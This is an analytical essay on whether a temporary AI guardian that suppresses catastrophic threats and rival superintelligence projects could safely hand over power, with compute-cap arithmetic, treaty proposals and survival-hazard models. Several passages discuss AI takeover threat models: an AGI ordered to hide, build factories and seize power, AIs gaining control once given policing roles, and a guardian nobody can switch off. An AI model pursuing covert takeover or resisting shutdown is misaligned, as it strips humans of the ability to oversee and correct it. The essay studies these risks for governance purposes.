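The guardian can do least about knowledge. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) grades the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, and rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. The same goes for trained models. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Even a government that had deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove it to its rivals. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few.

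Computing power is easier to control because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. The guardian could monitor the chips or melt them, as in Yudkowsky's example. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI work. They think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. But people would still know how to make chips, so somebody would have to keep looking for new factories.

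Skilled people are scarce too. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced research, few enough for inspectors to interview. But more people can learn the skills, and Barnett points out that restricting human researchers will matter far less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

A guardian with the cameras Goertzel imagined could deny everyone secrecy for as long as the cameras were running. A guardian therefore can't remove any of the four for good, because it can't erase the knowledge and can withhold the rest only while it, or something like it, keeps watch.

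### Why a fixed limit on computing power weakens

One way to stop rivals is to cap the number of chips that anyone may use without supervision. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 16 H100s or their equivalent. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap weakens over time because researchers find better algorithms and training data, which let them get the same capability from fewer chips.

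Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the requirement falls threefold every year. Training takes about 33,000 chips after one year and about 11,000 after two years. After ten years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and two chips are enough. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, ten years cut it by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Training still takes about 1,700 chips, which would cost more than $50 million at 2025 prices and be much harder to hide than two.

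The requirement drops to 16 chips after about 8 years at the faster rate and 22 years at the slower one. To keep the same system out of reach for longer, the authorities would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Computing power also gets cheaper. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and data, this would make the same capability about 3.4 million times cheaper in ten years, so a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $300. A guardian that controlled the chip factories could stop the hardware gains, but people could still improve algorithms without a factory.

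The example shows how quickly a cap becomes ineffective, but not when the danger begins, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence requires. If the true figure is a hundred times higher than I assumed, a threefold yearly fall in the requirement would make up the difference in a little over four years. The requirement can't fall forever, because every program needs some computing power. But the minimum may be low, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

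### How fast the requirement is falling

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only the first and largest stage of training. Most newer estimates are higher but very uncertain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used families of models trained in the same way to estimate how much capability rises with computing power alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to 50-fold. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. Two implied a yearly fall of four- or fivefold and the third about 20-fold, and Ho and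 colleagues could not explain the difference.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. It tracked the least computing power any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell 16-fold or 60-fold each year, depending on how one averages the levels. For example, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed another that the company had released seven and a half months earlier, while using about a tenth of the training computation.

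However, the results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the averages are not very reliable. A critic agreed that threefold was too low, but pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests, which exaggerates the progress. MIRI's analysis gave an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

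| Yearly fall in the requirement | Fall after ten years | Time for a 100,000-chip project to fit on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 22 years |
| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 8 years |
| 6-fold | 60 million-fold | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 10 billion-fold | 4 years |
| 20-fold | 10 trillion-fold | 3 years |

The rates in the bottom rows can't hold for a whole decade. At tenfold a year, a project that now fills a huge data centre would need only a hundred-thousandth of one chip by the end of it. The faster estimates describe a few recent years, and a guardian's planners would be unwise to extend them very far. But even three to five years of such progress would make the cap ineffective.

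These estimates also mostly describe catching up with what another developer has already done. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found that progress shared across the field had cut the computing power required 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Among the major developers, the computing power needed for one fairly low test score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. For the best models, however, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the amount used to train them had grown nearly 5,000-fold. A rival copying an old capability therefore benefits from the rapid fall in required computing power, but one trying to reach a new capability first probably still needs an enormous number of chips.

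Copying is currently fast. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A small group would need longer to train such a model because it lacks the large budgets of the companies that do, but it can download one instead.

### What a ban on research would change

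All these estimates come from years when companies were spending heavily to improve AI. A ban on research would slow progress, and Epoch AI's account of where the gains come from suggests the slowdown could be large.

Much of the gain seems to come from better data. Developers spend billions of dollars on data and also train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the computation. Rivals could use distillation to reach superintelligence only if a superintelligent model already existed, and a sensible guardian would not let them train on that model's output.

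Other gains appear only when developers train large models. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. A ban on large training runs would prevent developers from getting the larger gains or finding out which new ideas would produce them.

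If a ban slowed the yearly fall in the requirement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap in the example would last 22 years instead of 8, still far short of Goertzel's 200. For the cap to last 200 years, the requirement could fall by only about 4 per cent a year.

Slowing the average rate of progress may not be enough either, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power required about sevenfold, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another such idea could arrive with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start. The guardian's existence would also encourage the projects it forbids. MIRI notes that when one developer reaches a new level, everyone else learns that it is possible and tries to follow.

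### How rival AI differs from cheap weapons

Civilisation might survive a few of Bostrom's attackers if each destroyed only one city, but a single rival superintelligence could be catastrophic. If its makers can't control it, everyone could die, and if they can, they may be able to rule everyone else. A guardian could therefore stop 99.9 per cent of rival projects and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

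Unlike the apocalyptic residual, most people who build AI hope to get rich, protect their country or cure diseases. Potential rivals are therefore more numerous and better funded, but also easier to bargain with, because they have a lot to lose. For example, states might deter one another from building a superintelligence, but deterrence would not stop a suicidal terrorist.

A successful rival could also take the guardian's place. After a terrorist destroys a city, the next terrorist is just as dangerous, but a superintelligence that defeated the guardian could prevent any further rivals. That would end the threat, but only because a rival had won. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which institutions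 or values become so entrenched that later people can't change them. If a temporary guardian leaves too early, a permanent one that nobody chose could therefore replace it.

Unlike a weapon, a rival AI could become more intelligent than the guardian. Goertzel's Nanny, which is barred from quickly raising its own intelligence, might supervise people easily until some of them built a machine without that limit. The guardian would begin with a huge advantage, because it could control most of the world's chips and look for rivals while they were still weak. That advantage would shrink if the rivals' algorithms improved and its own did not. Letting the guardian improve itself would prevent this but would bring back the Friendly AI problem that the Nanny was meant to avoid.

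### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argues that the threat could get worse once researchers learn how to make AI do what its owners want.

He expects developers to build the first AGIs to follow orders, because that is easier than giving them good values and because the people in charge like power. He argues that the first owners probably won't use their AGI to stop everyone else. If AI improves fairly slowly, an early AGI won't be able to melt the world's chips with tiny machines. Its owners would have to sabotage other projects through software and then monitor the world for new ones. This plan might fail or start a nuclear war. Private owners may not have the nerve to try it. Governments are more likely to try, but their attempts are also more likely to lead to war.

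If nobody prevents it, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually one owner will tell their AGI to hide, build its own factories, perhaps underground or away from Earth, and take over once it is strong enough. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by betraying the others even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. The players get only one round because the first to strike probably wins, and new players keep joining.

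The risk of a strike depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of striking in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one strikes that year is then about 0.9 per cent with nine owners and 63 per cent with 1,000.

Herd accepted that this outcome is not inevitable. A few owners with similar values could act together to prevent anyone else from building an AGI. Nuclear deterrence has held so far, though with only nine nuclear states. A loose coalition of AIs and their owners could monitor the whole world for new projects, ideally through an encrypted system that preserved privacy, if one is possible. And if enough people see the danger, they will work harder to avoid it. After discussing the argument with readers, he concluded that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not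 indefinitely unless someone found a new way for them to cooperate.

One reader thought the argument contradicts itself by claiming both that whoever strikes first wins and that the protective act of stopping everyone else is hard. If striking first guaranteed victory, the first owner could do exactly that. I think this seriously weakens the argument, but it can be partly repaired. A takeover might be possible only for someone willing to kill a great many people. Decent owners would then hold back, but a later owner might not. It is also uncertain whether attackers have such an advantage. Some readers found it plausible for biological weapons but doubted it elsewhere.

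Herd's best hope is that the first people to control an AGI will agree on a worldwide moratorium and use their AI to enforce it. They would later launch a superintelligence with good values, before someone worse takes power. This is close to Goertzel's plan, which also ends by handing power to another machine.

### What a halt would have to keep enforcing

Scher and colleagues show how much work a halt would involve even without an AI guardian. Their treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a capability that initially took 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four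 years, and developers could then train for it without approval or monitoring.

The treaty therefore restricts research as well, and Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months probably needs some such restriction. Member states would also have to find existing chips, track new ones, inspect data centres, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

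The treaty has no end date and would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a similarly open-ended ban on superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build one safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea.

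Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. These conditions would need to be met only once. The others are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Those would have to continue after the halt ended, because someone could still build superintelligence unsafely even if a safe method existed.

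Scher and colleagues also admit that the halt might not last long enough. Countries outside the treaty, or members working in secret, might build a superintelligence. If leaders believed a hidden project was close to success, they would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build a superintelligence first.

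## The argument that the guardian must stay or the danger returns

Knowledge of how to cause a catastrophe could easily outlast any term that people set for a guardian, and so could the ability to build a rival superintelligence. This suggests an argument against every temporary guardian:

1. Some catastrophic threats will stay possible indefinitely.
2. Only powers like the guardian's can hold them down.
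3. At the handoff, those powers either lapse or continue.
4. If they lapse, the danger returns.
5. If they continue, guardianship has become permanent.

If this is right, the designers of a temporary guardian can offer lasting protection or a real departure, but not both.

The conclusion follows from premises 3, 4 and 5 alone. Premises 1 and 2 support premise 4, because if the threats remain and nothing else can stop them, removing the guardian's powers must bring the danger back. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 4 and about what "permanent" means in premise 5.

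In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) made a similar argument about banning advanced AI. He expected training to become so cheap that only a worldwide police state could keep the ban going for more than a few decades, though he called this conclusion uncertain. Governments would then have to choose between keeping the police state and letting the ban fail.

### What happens to each task

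The guardian's powers cover at least five tasks. Suppose someone plans to release an engineered disease. The guardian might make this harder by denying most people the necessary materials, just as it would deny them large amounts of computing power. It might also detect the preparations from purchases or camera footage, and then intercept the attacker before the release. If the disease were released anyway, the guardian could limit the damage with vaccines, air filters and quarantines. It would also suppress rival superintelligence projects, using the same cameras and robots against companies and governments.

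What becomes of these tasks depends on who takes them over:

| Task | Nobody | Human institutions | A successor AI | A reduced guardian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting preparations | Stops at once | Continues if states keep up mass surveillance | Continues | Continues for a few kinds of act |
| Intercepting them | Stops at once | Continues, with gaps where states don't cooperate | Continues | Continues for the same few acts |
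| Denying materials and computing power | Wears off over years | Continues if states inspect one another | Continues | Continues for the most dangerous items |
| Suppressing rival projects | Stops at once | Depends on states that may want to be rivals | Continues | Probably continues |
| Limiting damage | Lasts while people maintain the defences | Continues | Continues | Could pass to people |

If nobody takes over from the guardian, some of its protection lasts for a while. Air filters keep working as long as people change them, and a shortage of chips doesn't end overnight. Matthew Barnett considers a ban that raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level. The price of computation has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945, and at that rate seven to ten years of progress would cancel the increase. A guardian that had kept chips scarce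 would leave people with some protection for a similar period. But the shortage would not stop an attacker who already had everything he needed when the guardian's surveillance ended.

Human institutions could take over the watching. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. If this cost about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom describes the system to show how intensive surveillance could become, without recommending it. Since software would do most of the watching, such institutions would use much of the same machinery as the guardian, but under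 human control.

They would find it harder to suppress rival projects, because governments are among the most likely rivals. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze on AI if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Beijing would have the same doubt about Washington. Matthew Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which have survived repeated attempts to eliminate them because countries that cut their taxes attract foreign capital. He expects a country that broke an AI ban to gain far more than a tax haven does. An AI guardian that can overrule governments wouldn't have to rely on them to resist that temptation.

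A successor AI could perform all five tasks from its first day, so the handoff need not create a gap in protection. The difficulty is choosing the successor. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of a series on the alignment problem, points out that AIs can seize power more easily once people have voluntarily given them some. An AI that already runs the police can coerce people more easily than one locked in a laboratory. The successor would receive the guardian's cameras and robots along with its job, and every replacement is another chance to get the goals wrong. Carlsmith uses the word "hand-off" for people deferring to AIs entirely and no longer running the world, whereas many people would expect a temporary guardian to return control to humans.

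A reduced guardian might go on intercepting engineered diseases but leave medicine, farming and most of science to people. However, it could do much less and still be just as powerful. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. He quotes a warning that even if a government installed cameras in every home and used them only with a warrant for many years, they would be hard to dismantle, and somebody worse could later use them against the public.

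### Are the premises true?

Premise 1 is only that the threats stay possible, which is easy to defend. Premise 4 requires a stronger assumption, because the danger returns only if the threats are still likely when nobody is suppressing them.

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, defends something close to premise 2. New technologies are giving people outside government unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars want states to respond by watching their citizens more closely, but Torres argues that the same trend is weakening states' ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is a world order run by a friendly superintelligence, which the paper calls a "supersingleton".

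Bostrom has more confidence in states. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of current technology could stabilise a considerable share of the cases in which individuals can cause mass destruction. He also suggests partial measures for particular threats, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. If he is right, people could contain many of the threats without an AI guardian. But a state that watches everyone all the time has powers very like the guardian's, so his view counts against the claim that only an AI can contain the threats but does little to weaken the claim that such powers are needed.

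Torres's qualification about the present is more damaging to the argument. Premise 2 has to be true on the day the guardian leaves, and a temporary guardian is meant to change what people can do by then. Evidence that today's police could not stop a home-made plague is little help in predicting what police or vaccines could do 200 years from now.

Premise 3 is ambiguous because "those powers" covers several tasks. It is false if it means that all the powers lapse or all continue. It is true if it means that each power either lapses or continues, as any power must, but then premises 4 and 5 have to hold for each task separately, and they don't. Nobody becomes more likely to release a plague when the guardian gives up running farms and hospitals, and few people would call it rule by a machine if the guardian kept supplying vaccines.

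*Pause For Thought*, an essay on a debate about pausing AI, gives the simplest reason to believe premise 4. Campaigners had called for a six-month halt to the training of larger AI models. When the pause ended, everyone would be more or less where they had started. They might even be worse off because of compute overhang, which builds up when chips keep improving during a pause and developers can use all the extra computing power at once when it ends. Matthew Barnett thinks that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump will be when it ends. A guardian that held back AI for 200 years while the rest of science went ahead could create an enormous overhang.

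But people can do more in 200 years than in six months. If they spend the time building defences or learning how to make trustworthy AI, they will be better prepared when the guardian goes than when it arrived. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that even limited or temporary success in restraining AI can make a significant positive difference. Whether a guardian would make such a difference depends on what people do under its protection.

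People could also come out of guardianship less able to protect themselves. If a machine had caught every attacker for two centuries, nobody alive would have run a counter-terrorism investigation. Matthew Barnett worries about how long the effects of a surveillance state would last, and points out that decades of communist rule still influence how people in eastern Germany vote. If guardianship leaves people helpless or distrustful, it makes premise 4 true.

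### Three senses of "temporary"

Premise 5 depends on what people expected to end. "Temporary" can describe the holder of the powers, the protective function, or the scope of that function. One can end while another continues, as happened in Britain after the Second World War. The country replaced its wartime leader, Winston Churchill, in 1945 and ended food rationing, a wartime control, in 1954, but it still has an army for national defence.

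If all five premises are true, making protection temporary is a mistake, because people will need it for as long as the threats last. The premises don't rule out replacing one guardian with another, or narrowing a guardian's role so that it stops running the economy but continues to stop attacks.

Goertzel's Nanny is temporary in the first of these ways. Its own term ends when it hands over to another AI, but rule by AI may continue. Goertzel wrote that the Nanny "would not be intended to rule humanity on a permanent basis". Anyone who took this to mean that people would one day govern themselves could fairly object to another AI taking over.

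Goertzel's plan is still consistent with his premises. He called a permanent or very long restraint on new technology undesirable, which is a complaint about how much is restricted. A trustworthy successor could lift the restraint on most research and continue to prevent attacks. That would satisfy Goertzel, but not anyone who objects to living under a machine.

Premise 5 also conflates two kinds of permanence. A city may have a police force for ever, but its citizens can still vote each year to reform or abolish it. A guardian that nobody can switch off is permanent in a much worse way. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global machinery needed to enforce an AI pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. This worry is mainly that people would lose the ability to change the arrangement. Indefinite protection would be less alarming if they could revise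 or end it, although an attacker might also be able to switch it off.

An end date also makes little difference if it is remote enough. Matthew Barnett mentions William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity's period of reflection should perhaps last a million years. A guardian that left after that long would be temporary, but hardly anyone who fears permanent AI rule would be reassured.

### The nanny and the grown child

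Goertzel's comparison with a nanny contains a good reply to the simplest form of the objection. Stoves are as hot when a child is eighteen as they were when she was three, and there may be more traffic on the roads, but the nanny can leave because the child has learned not to touch the stove and to look before crossing. So even if a hazard is permanent, the protection against it may not have to be.

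The comparison works because a careful person can avoid most of the harm from stoves and roads, but it fails when the harm comes from someone else's choice. Looking both ways doesn't help much against a driver who is trying to run people over. Where the apocalyptic residual is the problem, almost everyone could be wise and peaceful and still die because one person in a million was not. Bostrom points out that if a single attacker can cause devastation, shrinking the residual doesn't prevent it unless the residual reaches zero. He doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could achieve this.

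For threats of this kind, growing up must mean gaining the power to stop that one person or survive what he does. Better character in everyone else helps only indirectly, perhaps by making people more willing to pay for good policing and public health. If people stop him by watching everyone, they will have taken over the nanny's job without outgrowing the need for it.

Adults can do without a nanny partly because traffic laws, police officers and fire brigades go on protecting them after she leaves. Humanity has no such outside protector, so it would have to build one before the AI guardian left.

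Children also grow up whether or not anyone plans for it, but nothing similar guarantees that a civilisation will be more capable after 200 years of protection. A guardian that stopped every attack early would give people little practice at stopping attacks themselves.

Rival AI projects fit the comparison somewhat better. As long as building a superintelligence takes thousands of skilled people and a great deal of money, general good sense reduces the danger, because many people must agree to work on it and a government or company must agree to fund it. If the cost falls far enough for a small group to build one, a single reckless group is enough to create the danger, and the comparison fails again.

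### When could the guardian leave?

If catastrophic threats never expire, a guardian that must stay until nobody can cause a catastrophe will stay forever. Setting such an end condition is worse than openly making the guardian permanent, because people might agree to it thinking the guardian was temporary.

A fixed date does not depend on whether people are ready, and they may not keep to it. Matthew Barnett finds that past moratoriums on technology have tended either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power plants.

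He expects a temporary ban on AI to turn out like the German one. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, since it might be hiding its intentions, and he doubts that researchers could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries. The backlog of unused computing power would give governments another reason to hesitate to lift the ban. A guardian programmed to leave on a set date would avoid this problem, but it would leave even if everybody could see that leaving was a mistake.

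The remaining option is to test whether people's institutions can find and stop attackers without the guardian's help, and whether they could contain an outbreak before it killed millions. People could pass such a test while every threat remained possible, just as the child could pass a test on crossing the road.

Whether the condition for the guardian's departure can be met depends on the standard it sets. The 2025 statement against superintelligence proposed a ban that would lift only with broad scientific consensus on safety. DebateUS objects in its beginner's guide, *Debating Superintelligence*, that scientists may never reach this consensus. Engineers can test the materials of a bridge, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate control over something smarter than all of them. People might likewise never meet a test that demands certainty about superintelligence. A more practical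 test would be whether people can stop a stated share of staged attacks, although the attackers in an exercise may be less inventive than real ones, and real ones may be waiting for the guardian to leave.

Someone must also judge the result. People could be too eager to be free of the guardian, while the guardian, or anyone whose position it protects, could keep finding reasons for it to stay.

Even honest judges would tend to delay. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure that people are ready. A 5 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster looks far worse than one more year of guardianship, so they wait. Unless they are much surer the next year, they wait again for the same reason. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would keep the guardian in place for ever.

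A reversible handoff would make the guardian less likely to stay indefinitely. If people could bring it back quickly, those judging whether it can leave would risk less by letting it go, and they would learn more from a year without it than from another year of exercises. But the guardian would have to return before the first serious attack succeeded, and there might not be time if a single release of a disease could kill billions.

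### Incoherent or unwise?

A proposal for a temporary guardian is incoherent if it combines the claims that the guardian will leave only when nobody can cause a catastrophe, that somebody will always be able to, and that the guardian will leave one day. It is also incoherent to claim both that only guardian-like powers can keep people safe and that people will be safe once those powers are gone. Goertzel's proposal avoids both contradictions because his Nanny hands its powers to another AI.

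A guardian could protect people for 200 years and then leave them at risk without contradiction. This might be a terrible idea, but the objection has to be that it is unwise, which depends on how great the risk is and what the alternatives are.

Carlsmith rejects the demand for a permanent guarantee. He distinguishes solving the alignment problem from "permanent safety", in which people are secure forever against AIs taking control. Seeking permanent safety strikes him as trying to "grip too hard". He would rather put future people in a position to get safe, superintelligent help with their own problems than try to solve all those problems in advance. He is writing about AI that escapes human control, not about guardians. By his definition, somebody could also solve the alignment problem when it was already too late to stop another AI from taking over. His view is a reason to stop asking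 for guarantees, but it doesn't show that any particular handoff would be safe.

Keeping the guardian has risks too. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently pernicious ideology captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A guardian has the same weakness, and no rival would be left to correct it. Matthew Barnett expects the benefits of a long pause to diminish over time, while the drawbacks could keep growing. If guardianship follows the same pattern, leaving could become the safer choice at some point, even though attackers could still do everything they could before.

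The argument that the threat never expires also applies to the guardian, which could misuse its powers or break down for as long as it has them. Keeping it forever is safer only if it is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the people it restrains would be without it.

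## What a protected period adds to the chance of survival

A guardian that leaves after 200 years may have made people much safer for good, or it may only have postponed a catastrophe by 200 years. Which of these happens depends mostly on how the yearly risk changes while the guardian is in charge. Nobody knows the real yearly risk, so the figures below are illustrations that use round numbers. The comparisons between them matter more than the exact values.

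### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it is 1 per cent a year, a civilisation that is still there in January has roughly a 1 per cent chance of ending by December. "Catastrophe" here means an event that ends civilisation for good. The chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

where λ is the hazard rate. The integral adds up the hazard from now until t, and the exponential turns the total into a chance of survival. If the total is 0.1, people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it is 1, they have 37 per cent, and if it is 5, less than 1 per cent. It makes no difference how the hazard is spread out. One century at 1 per cent a year is as dangerous as ten centuries at 0.1 per cent a year, because both add up to 1.

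A perfect guardian reduces the hazard to zero while it serves, so the total hazard comes entirely from the years after the handoff.

### If the danger stays the same

Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year and never changes. People would then survive for 100 years on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 200. If a guardian protects them perfectly for the first 200 years, the average rises to 300.

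Those 200 years are valuable to the people who live in them, but when the guardian leaves, everyone's prospects are the same as when it arrived. The guardian raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years from about 0.005 per cent to 0.03 per cent. The chance of surviving indefinitely is zero with or without it.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) finds the same pattern for any constant level of risk. He uses a model from Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century guarantees that century and leaves the later risk unchanged, which raises the total to five. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total rises from 999 centuries to 1,000.

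In both cases, removing one century's risk is worth exactly one century. The value doesn't rise with the danger, because a greater danger also means that the people who get through this century will probably not last much longer. Removing the risk for N centuries is worth N centuries, so on this model Goertzel's 200-year Nanny would be worth two.

The answer changes if later centuries are better than earlier ones, perhaps because more people are alive and they live better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far in the future it is, removing a 20 per cent risk from this century is worth five times the value of the present century. If it grows with the square of that distance, removing the risk is worth 45 times the value of the present century. Postponing a catastrophe is then more attractive, but postponement still doesn't give people any chance of avoiding one for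 ever.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, applies similar reasoning to AI projects. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise to superintelligence that leaves people little time to react. Dewey argues that if every project carries some risk of a disastrous fast takeoff, the chance of survival will decay exponentially until somebody ends the period of risk. For instance, if one project finishes each year and each has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of survival halves about every 34 years.

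Dewey thinks four kinds of strategy could plausibly end this period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI to gain the power it needs, or some other decisive technological advantage. A strategy has to deal with projects that can't or won't control their AI properly. A temporary guardian could stop such projects, but if equally reckless ones start up after the handoff, the chance of survival goes back to halving every 34 years.

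### If the danger falls

Now suppose that the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all future time is 0.01 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.72, so people have a 49 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely even without a guardian.

The chance of surviving indefinitely is much higher, about 96 per cent, if a perfect guardian covers the first 200 years and the underlying danger keeps falling in the meantime. The underlying danger is the hazard people would face if the guardian left that day. It halves four times over the 200 years, so by the end both it and the total hazard still to come are one-sixteenth of what they were at the start.

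However, if the hazard stops falling when the guardian arrives and starts falling again only when it leaves, people still face the whole 0.72, and their chance of survival is still 49 per cent. The table gives other possibilities. In every row, the hazard halves every 50 years once nobody is protecting people.

| Underlying danger during the 200 years | Hazard at handoff | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
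| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every 50 years | 0.06% a year | 96% |
| Halves every 100 years | 0.25% a year | 83% |
| Stays the same | 1% a year | 49% |
| Doubles | 2% a year | 24% |

In the last row, people would have been safer in the long run without a guardian. This could happen if they forgot how to protect themselves, or if a large stock of unused computing power built up during the guardian's term.

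The top row is easy to assume without noticing. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán studies how the value of a risk reduction depends on its "persistence", or how long it lasts. A law that restricts computing power might last five years before the next government repeals it, while an asteroid shield could work for thousands of years. The model lowers the risk for the chosen number of years and then returns to the original schedule, as if the protection had never happened. That is reasonable for an asteroid shield, which doesn't affect what else people do about risk. But a guardian that runs the world's police and decides which research may go ahead could easily change the schedule.

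If the danger keeps falling, the early years of protection add the most to the chance of survival. A 50-year guardian would raise that chance from 49 to 70 per cent, and a 100-year guardian would raise it to 83 per cent. Extending the term from 200 years to 400 adds only about 4 percentage points, because little danger remains by then.

### Possible for ever but still survivable

In the second example the hazard never reaches zero. After 1,000 years it is still about one in 100 million a year, so a catastrophe is always possible. But people have a good chance of never suffering one, because the hazard over all future years adds up to a finite total. In general, indefinite survival is possible if and only if this total is finite.

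*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that the hazard is above zero at every level of technology, and concludes that people can avoid catastrophe only if the world is roughly on course to grow ever safer.

A hazard can also shrink towards zero too slowly for people to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose it is 1/(100 + t) after t years, so that it starts at 1 per cent, falls to half of that after 100 years and to a quarter after 300. The chance of survival is then 100/(100 + t), which is 10 per cent after 900 years and 1 per cent after 9,900. A guardian that covered the first 200 years would triple the chance of reaching any later date, but that chance would still shrink towards zero. If the hazard is instead 100/(100 + t)², it also starts at 1 per cent, but its total over all time is 1, and people have a 37 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

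This weakens the argument that a guardian must stay because the danger would return without it. In the second example, the danger does return at the handoff, when the hazard jumps from zero to 0.06 per cent a year, but people who leave the guardian's protection then still have a 96 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

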